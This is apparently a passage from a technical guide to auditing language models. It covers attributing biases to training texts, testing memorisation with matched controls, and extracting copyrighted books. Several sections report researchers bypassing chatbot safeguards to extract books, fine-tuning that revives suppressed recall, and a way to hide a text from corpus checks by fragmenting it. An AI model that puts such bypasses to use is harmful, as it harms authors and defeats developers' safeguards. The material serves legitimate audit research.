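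One example suggests why the two differ. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about someone else, a professor named Alemayehu G. Mariam, so the model may have guessed the city from the first name. An auditor looking for bias would want to find such a passage, but a search for the fact itself would miss it. However, the experiment added passages at the end of training rather than removing them from the start, so it does not show that the model would have failed without them.

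#### Repeated facts and misleading matches

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which the model could have learned only from their documents. Some documents described made-up computer functions that always return the same value. They varied the number of documents about each function and, in some runs, added distractors that copied the test question's format but were about an irrelevant function. They measured recall, the share of the N documents containing a fact that appeared in the top N results when ranked by attribution.

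As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 performed well throughout because each invented function had a unique name. It would have less of an advantage in tracing a bias about nurses, since "nurse" and "she" appear in many irrelevant texts. The drop in recall with repetition is more worrying for a bias audit, because a stereotype may be spread over thousands of documents.

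Yu and colleagues identified two causes. First, a document's score averages over all its tokens, but only a few of them state the fact. Second, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Once the model has learned the fact and p is 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, so the tokens that taught the fact add little to the score.

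Two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. One replaced the loss with −log[p ÷ (1 − p)], whose gradient does not have the factor 1 − p, and the other scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. For gradient similarity in one difficult setting, recall was 1% with the standard method, 30% with top-token scoring alone, 35% with the new loss alone, and 100% with both.

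The new loss also improved results in a removal test on a separate set of facts. When the researchers removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest with the new loss and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% when they used TRAK's original scores. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Top-token scoring made little difference on these facts, so an auditor cannot assume that ten tokens is always the right number. The main experiments involved only fine-tuning and one-token answers, so it is still unclear how well the improvement would carry over to a bias that a model learned in pre-training.

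### Attributing a trait instead of one answer

Ordinary influence functions attribute a model's whole answer to training examples, so if an answer about nurses also mentions a car park, they may rank texts about car parks highly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) addresses this by attributing a trait rather than the whole answer.

One method for attributing a trait to training examples starts with a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the trait from that activity. The gradient of the activity in this direction then replaces the query gradient in the influence formula. The result estimates how much each training text contributed to the trait, with less weight on the other content of the model's answer.

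In one test, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The top themes found in the training data using ordinary influence functions included legal terms and tax relief, while those found using Concept Influence included criminality and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues also tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned, including the insecure code and bad medical advice known to cause emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the models, and had a language model rate how "evil" they were. Concept Influence identified the responsible examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a more "evil"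 model than training on all of them.

Concept Influence took about as long as ordinary influence functions, at 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples. A simpler method, which measures only how strongly each text activates the trait direction, took 57 seconds. The simpler method sometimes failed completely when the training data and the trait seemed unrelated, as with mistakes in school mathematics and "evil" answers. But on a real collection of assistant conversations, it gave the best results of any method. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on all the data, and an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

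The approach suits bias because a bias is a tendency across many answers, each of which contains much irrelevant detail. But Kowal and colleagues tested "evil" behaviour and sycophancy in fine-tuning, not social bias or pre-training. An auditor would first have to check that the direction represents the bias. A probe trained on stereotyped sentences about women might only detect that a sentence is about women, and the auditor would then attribute the bias to every text that mentions them. Testing the probe on sentences that mention women without stereotyping them would reveal this mistake.

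### From a shortlist to a tested cause

None of these methods is accurate enough to establish a cause by itself. The following procedure uses them to choose a group of texts and then tests the group by retraining.

1. Define the behaviour as one number, such as the average gap between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" in 200 sentences about nurses. Set aside half of the sentences for the final test.
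2. Search the corpus with BM25 and a phrase index, and rank the texts separately with an influence method. Keep the top results from both, since they tend to find different texts.
3. Read a sample of the results, discard the obvious errors, and add near copies and paraphrases of the remaining texts.
4. Fix the group before retraining. Choosing it after seeing the results would make a chance effect look real.
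5. Train small models on the full data, on the data without the group, and on the data without a random set of texts. The random set should have the same number of tokens and come from the same sources. Use several seeds for each, and keep the total amount of training equal.
6. Compare the results on the sentences set aside in step 1, and check that general language ability has not changed.

Suppose the auditor trains five models of each kind, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds. The average gap is 1.50 with the full data, 1.10 without the shortlist and 1.47 without the random texts. Removing the shortlist therefore lowers the gap by 0.37 more than random removal does. The standard error of that difference is 0.10 × √(2 ÷ 5) = 0.063, so the difference is almost six times the standard error. These gaps mean that "she" is about 4.5 times as likely as "he" with the full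 data and 3 times as likely without the shortlist.

The comparison with random removal is necessary because removing any text can change a model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues that made this comparison for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random ones.

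If the shortlist contains most of the corpus's texts about nurses, for example, removing it may affect the model differently from removing random texts simply because the retrained model has learned less about nursing. The auditor could check this by leaving the texts in and changing only their pronouns, as in the Pythia experiment.

#### Can a smaller model stand in for a large one?

The case for using small models comes mainly from Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave small models a lower loss did the same for a model with 760 million weights. Results from models with 57 million weights, which took 175 times less computing to train, generally correlated strongly with those from the large model. The correlation held even on some tests where the small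 models answered no better than chance.

The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, especially for the smallest models, which had 40 million weights. The study also compared whole datasets by their loss, whereas an auditor wants to know how a few thousand documents affect a bias. Repeating the removal at two or three model sizes would be safer, and would show whether the effect stays the same, grows or disappears.

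### What remains unproven for leading models

The largest models in these removal tests had about 8 billion weights, and the researchers only fine-tuned them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues mention the use of influence functions on a larger model, with 52 billion weights. But Chang and colleagues note that earlier studies of large models traced only a few answers and searched only a small part of the corpus. They also consider removing examples and retraining intractable for full-scale pre-training, so researchers have little evidence about how accurate the rankings are at that scale.

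Storage is another obstacle. If TrackStar's index grew in proportion to the text, it would need about 3 petabytes for the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train the largest Olmo 3 model. The methods that start from a single finished model do not separate pre-training from post-training. None of these tests covered reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training answers.

An auditor of a leading model can therefore report that removing certain texts reduced a bias in smaller models trained on similar data. The auditor should label any claim that this would also reduce the bias in the released model as an extrapolation.

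## Testing whether a model has memorised a text

Memorised text is easier to trace to its source than a bias is, because an auditor can search the corpus for the words. Showing that the model memorised the text is harder, because a good language model can also produce a predictable passage that was not in its training data.

### The standard test

The auditor takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words of English.

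In the greedy version, the software picks the most probable token at every step, so the answer is the same every time and one attempt is enough. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the greedy answer may be a poor guide to what users will see.

The probabilistic version calculates how likely the model is to produce the exact ending when it picks tokens at random:

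P(ending) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token of the ending given the 50-token opening, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the opening and the first token, and so on. An auditor who has the weights can feed in the whole passage and read off all 50 probabilities in one pass, without generating any text.

The two versions can disagree, as these invented cases show.

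| Probabilities of the 50 correct tokens | Greedy version | Probability of the whole ending |
|---|---|---|
| 49 at 0.99, and one at 0.40 where a wrong token has 0.45 | Fails | 24% |
| All at 0.9 | Succeeds | 0.5% |
| All at 0.6 | Succeeds | 8 in a trillion |

In the first case, the greedy version misses a text that the model would produce in about one try out of four.

If the probability of the ending is p, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, n has to satisfy

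1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − p)

At p = 0.01, this gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 tries. When p is small, the number of tries is close to 3 ÷ p. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits this way of counting attempts to Hayes and colleagues.

### Predictable text that looks memorised

A test can succeed for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data, and it copied 70.1% exactly. It also copied 70.6% of 3,000 passages published after its training data ended.

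Even serious methods can wrongly count copying as memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) search for a string of tokens, often nonsense, that makes a model output a target text. They count the text as memorised if the string is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues used a modified version of this method on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt that made it output a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The second prompt contained several words from the remark.

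Schwarzschild and colleagues checked their method on random strings and recent news articles, and it did not wrongly flag any of them as memorised. However, they ran these checks on Pythia models, while their main results came from other models. Neither kind of text resembled the famous quotations they were testing, either.

Short matches are a more common problem. Cooper and colleagues criticise a 2026 measure of how much of a book a model has memorised, because it counts any run of five matching words. The measure's prompts also summarise the plot in detail, so the model may get names and phrases from them.

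### Text that a model completes without having seen it

Extraction is still evidence of memorisation, even though models can sometimes complete a text that was not in their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

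Many of these passages had near copies in the corpus, or shared shorter runs of words with other documents. Others followed a simple pattern, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment with OLMo-2-1B and found that the memorised passages included many software licences and other boilerplate. This may explain why near copies are so common. A licence notice exists in many versions with different names and years, so deleting one version leaves the rest.

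Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They fine-tuned models on specially constructed data, such as short overlapping pieces of a target text. The models then completed six chosen texts word for word, although the data contained no long run of words from any of them. They conclude that a definition of "in the training data" based on shared runs of words can be gamed.

Cooper and colleagues reply that completing a deleted passage from its near copies is still memorisation, because the model has seen the content and near copies of a training text should count as training text. They add that a successful completion is evidence only when compared with how often the same test succeeds on unseen text, so the failure of one test does not discredit another that is properly calibrated.

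Another result from Liu and colleagues supports the first part of this reply. When they used a stricter filter, which also deleted text that only partly matched a passage, the share of passages the new models could complete fell from about 40% to about 1%. The fine-tuning result is harder to answer. A developer could cut a text into overlapping pieces and truthfully say the corpus does not contain it. If an auditor finds strong signs of memorisation but no match in the corpus, they should search again for shorter fragments.

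The dispute also limits what an author can conclude when a model completes a passage. A model that recites a chapter of a novel has very probably memorised it, but may have learned it from another edition or from long quotations on other websites.

### The matched comparison

To address both errors, Cooper and colleagues propose running the same test on control texts that the model cannot have memorised. The controls should have the same source, format and length as the texts suspected of being memorised, which the paper calls candidates. The controls' scores show how high a text can score just by being predictable.

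They turn this comparison into a statistical procedure called a conformal test:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the way of scoring and the acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any scores.
2. Collect control texts in the same way as the candidates, but from after the model's training data ended.
3. Score every control, for example by the probability of its ending, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
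4. Multiply the false-positive rate by the number of controls plus one, and round down. If the result is K, the Kth-highest control score is the threshold.
5. Score the candidate in the same way, and call it memorised only if it scores above the threshold. A tie does not count.

With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a candidate must score above the tenth-highest control. If the model never saw the candidate, its score is of the same kind as the controls' and is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the tenth-highest control only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%.

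The auditor can also report how unusual a candidate's score is:

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If three of the 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is (3 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.4%. With 999 controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.1%, so an auditor who wants a false-positive rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 controls.

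The conformal test is a kind of membership inference, but it detects only texts the model has memorised strongly enough to stand out from the controls.

#### What can go wrong with the controls

The test meets its target false-positive rate only on average over the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate would be between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of those sets.

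The false positive rate also applies to each candidate separately. An auditor who tests 5,000 unseen texts at a false positive rate of 1% should expect about 50 false positives. To keep the chance of any false positive to 5% with the simplest correction, the auditor would need 99,999 controls.

If the controls are less predictable than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the auditor will call too many texts memorised. Someone testing legal boilerplate against controls from recent novels would make this mistake.

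Controls that contain text from before the training cutoff can lower the estimated memorisation rate. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls included such text. Some of these scored so high that, at the strictest setting, the estimated rate was only 0.44%. Removing the 12 raised it to 3.06%. Auditors should therefore check the highest-scoring controls by hand and not rely on publication dates.

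### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, all in the training data. The controls came from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token opening, and the researchers varied the length of the ending. The table gives the results of the greedy version.

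| Length of ending | Training texts reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls | False positives as a share of apparent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

An auditor who tested only training texts with 10-token endings would report that the model had memorised 7.54% of them, but predictability could account for about a quarter of that figure. Comparing the results with those for the controls doesn't show which matches are false. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so even 5% is too high an estimate of the share due to predictability.

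In the probabilistic version, longer endings reveal more memorisation, although the table might suggest the opposite. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token ending had to have a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because the model could predict some unseen endings almost perfectly. For a 50-token ending, the threshold was 0.0000089, or about 1 in 110,000. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the model had memorised 2.64% of the 50-token endings and 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

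### Testing whole books

Average rates can hide large differences between individual works. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 at random. The other 100 included popular titles, obscure titles and works by authors suing Meta.

They moved a 100-token window through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half of the window given the first. They then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one second half whose probability was above a chosen threshold. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table compares three models trained on Books3.

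| Book and model | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| First *Harry Potter* book, Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| First *Harry Potter* book, Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, but its average extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. A developer could truthfully quote that average in court even though the model had memorised some novels almost in full.

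The researchers also tried to recover the whole text of the first *Harry Potter* book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words and repeatedly fed its own output back to it. They otherwise helped only by supplying a chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method failed to recover most of the other books they tried.

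In one control, the researchers tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The only endings it could produce were those of widely copied quotations, such as a passage from the King James Bible. An auditor who finds a few memorised passages in a book should therefore check whether they are famous quotations before concluding that the developer used the book.

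#### Setting a threshold for each book

The 200-book study counted an ending as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. The researchers chose this threshold to be cautious, and Cooper and colleagues later measured how cautious it was. They paired each of four books from Books3 with a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They then used the highest passage score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

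The researchers first had to remove older text from the newer books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data.

| Older book | Newer book | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
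| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

A probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ can still be meaningful because it is the product of 50 probabilities, each about 0.29 if they were all equal. No new prose by the same author scored higher than this, so if an older passage does, the author's style and subject cannot fully explain why the model predicts it so well.

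These thresholds have no guaranteed false-positive rate. The windows in a book overlap and share a subject, so they are not independent samples, and each threshold depends on one passage in one book. Coverage falls only moderately when the threshold is 100,000 times higher (last column), which is reassuring. The result for *Killer Instinct* also helps, since it shows that the method does not find memorisation in every book in the training data.

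### Memorised text that a model would almost never output

Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of producing an ending that has a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries per second, this would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting a text as extractably memorised only if its score is above the threshold from the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts would be nearly certain to produce it. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text meets the first condition, and 12.3% meets both when the limit is 100,000 attempts.

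Which figure is more useful depends on the question. Someone worried that users will see a private address needs to know how likely the model is to output it. A court deciding whether the weights contain a copy of a novel may care more about the larger figure.

A low probability does not guarantee that a text is safe from extraction either. Beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of picking one at random, can find some improbable texts. Using about as much compute as 20 ordinary attempts per passage, it recovered exact endings covering 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code*. These included 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

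### What a failed test means

A score below the threshold is no evidence that the model did not memorise the text. The conformal test limits how often an auditor wrongly calls an unseen text memorised, but not how often the auditor misses a memorised text. The memorisation rates it produces are therefore lower bounds.

Changing the prompt can reverse the result. In the 200-book study, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. The weights were the same in both tests, so an auditor who used only the shorter openings would have missed most of the memorised text.

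An auditor who finds nothing should report the length of the opening, the token selection method and the threshold, and say only that this test did not detect memorisation. A sensible next step is to try longer openings, using the same length for the controls, since more context also makes unseen text easier to predict.

### Allowing small differences

An exact-match test will fail if the model writes "Mom" where the book has "Mum". Near-verbatim tests allow a few differences, usually measured by edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token ending.

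The probability of a near-verbatim match is the sum of the probabilities of every ending within that distance, but there are far too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about five million ways to replace a single token in a 50-token ending. The researchers used beam search to find the most probable variants and added up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total.

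Under exact matching, someone could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* within 100,000 attempts. Near-verbatim matching raised that share to 18.7%. At very low probabilities, however, near-verbatim matching found less than exact matching because the lower bound missed too many variants.

Allowing differences also makes it easier for unseen text to match, so an auditor needs to recalculate the threshold, which rose from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶ for *The Hunger Games*. A near-verbatim match shows only that the model memorised something very close to the candidate, not necessarily its exact wording.

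### The effect of surrounding text

In ordinary use, a model rarely receives the opening of a training text on its own, because a system prompt, a user's question or a retrieved web page may come before it. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 50,000 passages of web text. They calculated the probability of each passage's 32-token ending three times: with only the opening, with a related document before the opening, and with an unrelated document before the opening.

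The largest group of passages was extractable in all three conditions. Adding a document made some passages extractable, but more often it pushed a passage below the extraction threshold. Almost all of these changes involved passages already close to the threshold. The added document affected the results much less with openings of 128 tokens than with openings of 32.

In their main analysis, Satvaty and colleagues used one fixed threshold, equivalent to an average probability of about 0.61 per token, and did not use texts the model had never seen to set it. Some of the passages they call extractable may therefore have been predictable rather than memorised. This is a particular concern for passages close to the threshold, because a related document in the training data could make an ending easier to guess even if the model had never seen that ending.

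To find out what users might see, an auditor should run both the test and its controls with the system prompt and documents that the product normally adds. Commercial chatbots may also refuse to continue a text or filter their output, so results from the model alone do not apply to them directly.

### Models that do not write from left to right

The standard test assumes that a model predicts one token after another. Diffusion language models instead start with a sequence of hidden tokens and fill in several at a time. To test one, Luo and colleagues hide some of the tokens in a training text and check whether the model restores them. The hidden tokens can be anywhere in the text, and hiding the second half gives a version of the standard test.

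The chance that a model recovers hidden text exactly depends on how many steps it takes to fill it in. Suppose two tokens are hidden and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. If it fills in both at once, the chance of getting both right is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it fills in one first, and getting that one right raises the probability of the other to 0.9, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Luo and colleagues prove that taking more steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that the model fills in the tokens in the same order and that seeing more correct tokens never makes the rest harder to recover. Since the order usually varies between runs, they average the probability over several runs.

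#### Image models

Many image generators start from random noise and gradually refine the whole picture, so an auditor can't supply an opening for the model to continue or simply multiply token probabilities. Instead, the auditor can prompt the model with a training image's caption, generate many pictures from different random noise, and measure how close the nearest one is to the original.

An image model can't be expected to reproduce a training image exactly, so the choice of distance measure matters more than it does for text. Pixel-by-pixel comparison can score pictures of unrelated objects as similar because both have plain white backgrounds, and can miss a copy shifted slightly to one side. The auditor should look at the closest pairs of images as well as their scores.

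A matched comparison is just as necessary for image models, because a model may draw a national flag correctly without having memorised any particular picture of it. The conformal test needs only a score for each candidate and control, so an auditor could score each image by its similarity to the closest generated picture. The controls would be captioned images of the same kind that first appeared after the model was trained, and the auditor would generate the same number of pictures for each candidate and control.

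## How readily released models reproduce training text

Whether a memorised text reaches a user depends on what people ask the model and on the developer's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A model that almost never quotes a novel in ordinary conversation may still reproduce most of it when someone deliberately tries to extract it. A safeguard that works in the released product may fail once a customer trains the model further. An auditor therefore needs to test deliberate extraction, ordinary use and the safeguards separately.

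### Extracting books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test than open models because outsiders usually cannot see token probabilities, and a chatbot may not continue a text it is given. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models. They supplied only the opening words of each book, so the rest had to come from the model.

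They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in long, almost exact passages. The calculation has four steps:

1. Software finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, then drops any shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then drops any shorter than 100 words.
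4. It adds up the matching words that are left and divides by the length of the book.

Suppose an output matches 60 words of an 80,000-word book, differs for three words, and then matches another 55. Step 3 joins the two runs into a passage with 115 matching words, which adds 115 ÷ 80,000, or 0.14 percentage points, to the recall. An isolated match of 90 words adds nothing because it is below the 100-word minimum. The team relied on length to rule out coincidence because it had neither the training data nor the token probabilities. Its minimum is more than twice as long as the usual 50 tokens.

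The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

| Model | Did the team bypass safeguards? | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book when the researchers simply asked them to. GPT-4.1's safeguards took about 20 times as many attempts to bypass as Claude's, and the model refused to continue after the first chapter.

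These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because each comes from the single run that produced the most text, and the settings differed between models. They are also unusual. Most of the book experiments gave a recall of 10% or less, even though the team had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have heavily memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly the whole text of four books, two of them in copyright.

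The researchers ran the tests in August and September 2025 and told the four companies about the results. Three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models have since been superseded, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on a current product.

### Recall revived by further training

Safeguards can stop a model from producing a memorised text without removing the text from its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for such text by fine-tuning three models: DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained each one to turn a summary of part of a plot into a complete passage in the style of a named author. The task looks harmless and resembles what a commercial writing assistant might do.

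The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They generated 100 answers for each passage and measured coverage, the share of each book's words that fell within a run of at least five matching words in any of the answers.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning, coverage reached 85–90% for some books, and one match exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels still averaged 48.5% coverage on books by 32 other writers.

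Further comparisons suggest the text came from earlier training. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in pre-training, and training on familiar text brings back other memorised text.

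Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct check because its weights are public from before and after post-training. Coverage was as high as 92% in the base model, fell to 10.5–24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose to 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

Customers who fine-tune GPT-4o through the developer's own service can get it to reproduce more memorised text than the released version does. An auditor who tested only the released version would have seen a few short matches and might have concluded that the model had memorised little. Further training also exposed suppressed knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments. If a developer offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights, the auditor should also test a fine-tuned copy and, where possible, the base model.

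#### How much of the coverage is memorised text

Cooper and colleagues criticise this measure for its five-word matches and its detailed prompts. Each summary was about half as long as its passage and described the same events in the same order. Liu and colleagues discarded any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through the summary.

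Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the counting method also inflates the total. A book divided into 300 passages yields 30,000 answers, or about 100 times as much text as the book. If even one answer contains a phrase such as "two cups on the table", the measure counts every occurrence of that phrase in the book.

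Liu and colleagues estimated how often such matches happen by chance. They compared 30 books with answers that the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of unrelated books, and average coverage was 11.1%. When the summaries were of the same 30 books, it was 35.2%, so chance explains only part of the result. But a summary of an unrelated book cannot leak the target's wording, so this control does not address the objection about prompts.

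They also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its passage and the longest match the models produced. This suggests that the summaries didn't produce the long matches, but the dispute is mainly about short ones. A better control would give the fine-tuned models summaries of books published after their training data ended. Any coverage above chance would then have to come from the summaries or from predictable prose.

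Until someone runs that control, the longer matches are the best guide. This table compares total coverage with the share of each book in matches of 50 words or more.

| Book and model | Coverage by runs of 5 words or more | Coverage by runs of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
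| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Average for books by authors not used in fine-tuning | 48.5% | About 3% |

Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction and agrees that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. An earlier experiment had used fine-tuning to get pieces of *New York Times* articles out of ChatGPT. The evidence is therefore strong that fine-tuning makes models reproduce long passages from some well-known books, but much weaker that it makes them reproduce most of a typical book. Cooper also criticises the paper for not reporting the experiments' cost, which would help show how practical the method is.

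The three models' scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or more. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. But the models also received the same summaries, so leakage could explain some of the agreement.

#### Filters on the output

Some safeguards filter text after the model has generated it, so they can keep working after fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had been about to quote. This filter lowered some of Gemini's scores but was not reliable. Long matches from Gemini's answers still covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*, one of the books that triggered it. An auditor should test the model with and without its filters, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without them.

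### Reproduction in ordinary use

Extraction tests use prompts designed to make a model reproduce training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often models do this when nobody is trying to extract the text. It used three open-data base models: Comma, with 7 billion weights; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B.

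The researchers compared five kinds of input, from no prompt to the first 50 tokens of a training document. For each, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the model's training corpus for matches. They removed any everyday or related sentence that itself appeared in the corpus. The table gives the share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, with 95% intervals. For DFM Decoder, it counts only matches with the Danish corpus.

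| Input | Comma | DFM Decoder | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% (16.9–18.4) | 11.0% (10.4–11.6) | 41.4% (40.4–42.4) |
| One common word | 10.9% (10.3–11.5) | 3.3% (2.9–3.6) | 8.6% (8.1–9.2) |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% (0.7–1.2) | 0.4% (0.3–0.5) | 0.8% (0.5–1.1) |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 2.1% (1.8–2.5) | 2.8% (2.3–3.4) | 1.7% (1.3–2.1) |
| Opening of a training document | 13.6% (12.0–15.2) | 10.1% (8.6–11.7) | 9.0% (7.6–10.5) |

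Everyday sentences rarely led to long matches, but repeated use raises the chance of seeing one. When the researchers generated ten outputs for each sentence, between 3.3% and 7.2% of the sentences produced at least one long match.

Most of the longest matches in unprompted outputs were text that exists in many copies, such as software licences, code and page templates, which makes the high unprompted rates less alarming. About 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code. Of the rest, 8.7% contained a long match, close to the 6.3% when the model was prompted with the openings of training documents. DFM Decoder mostly reproduced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers.

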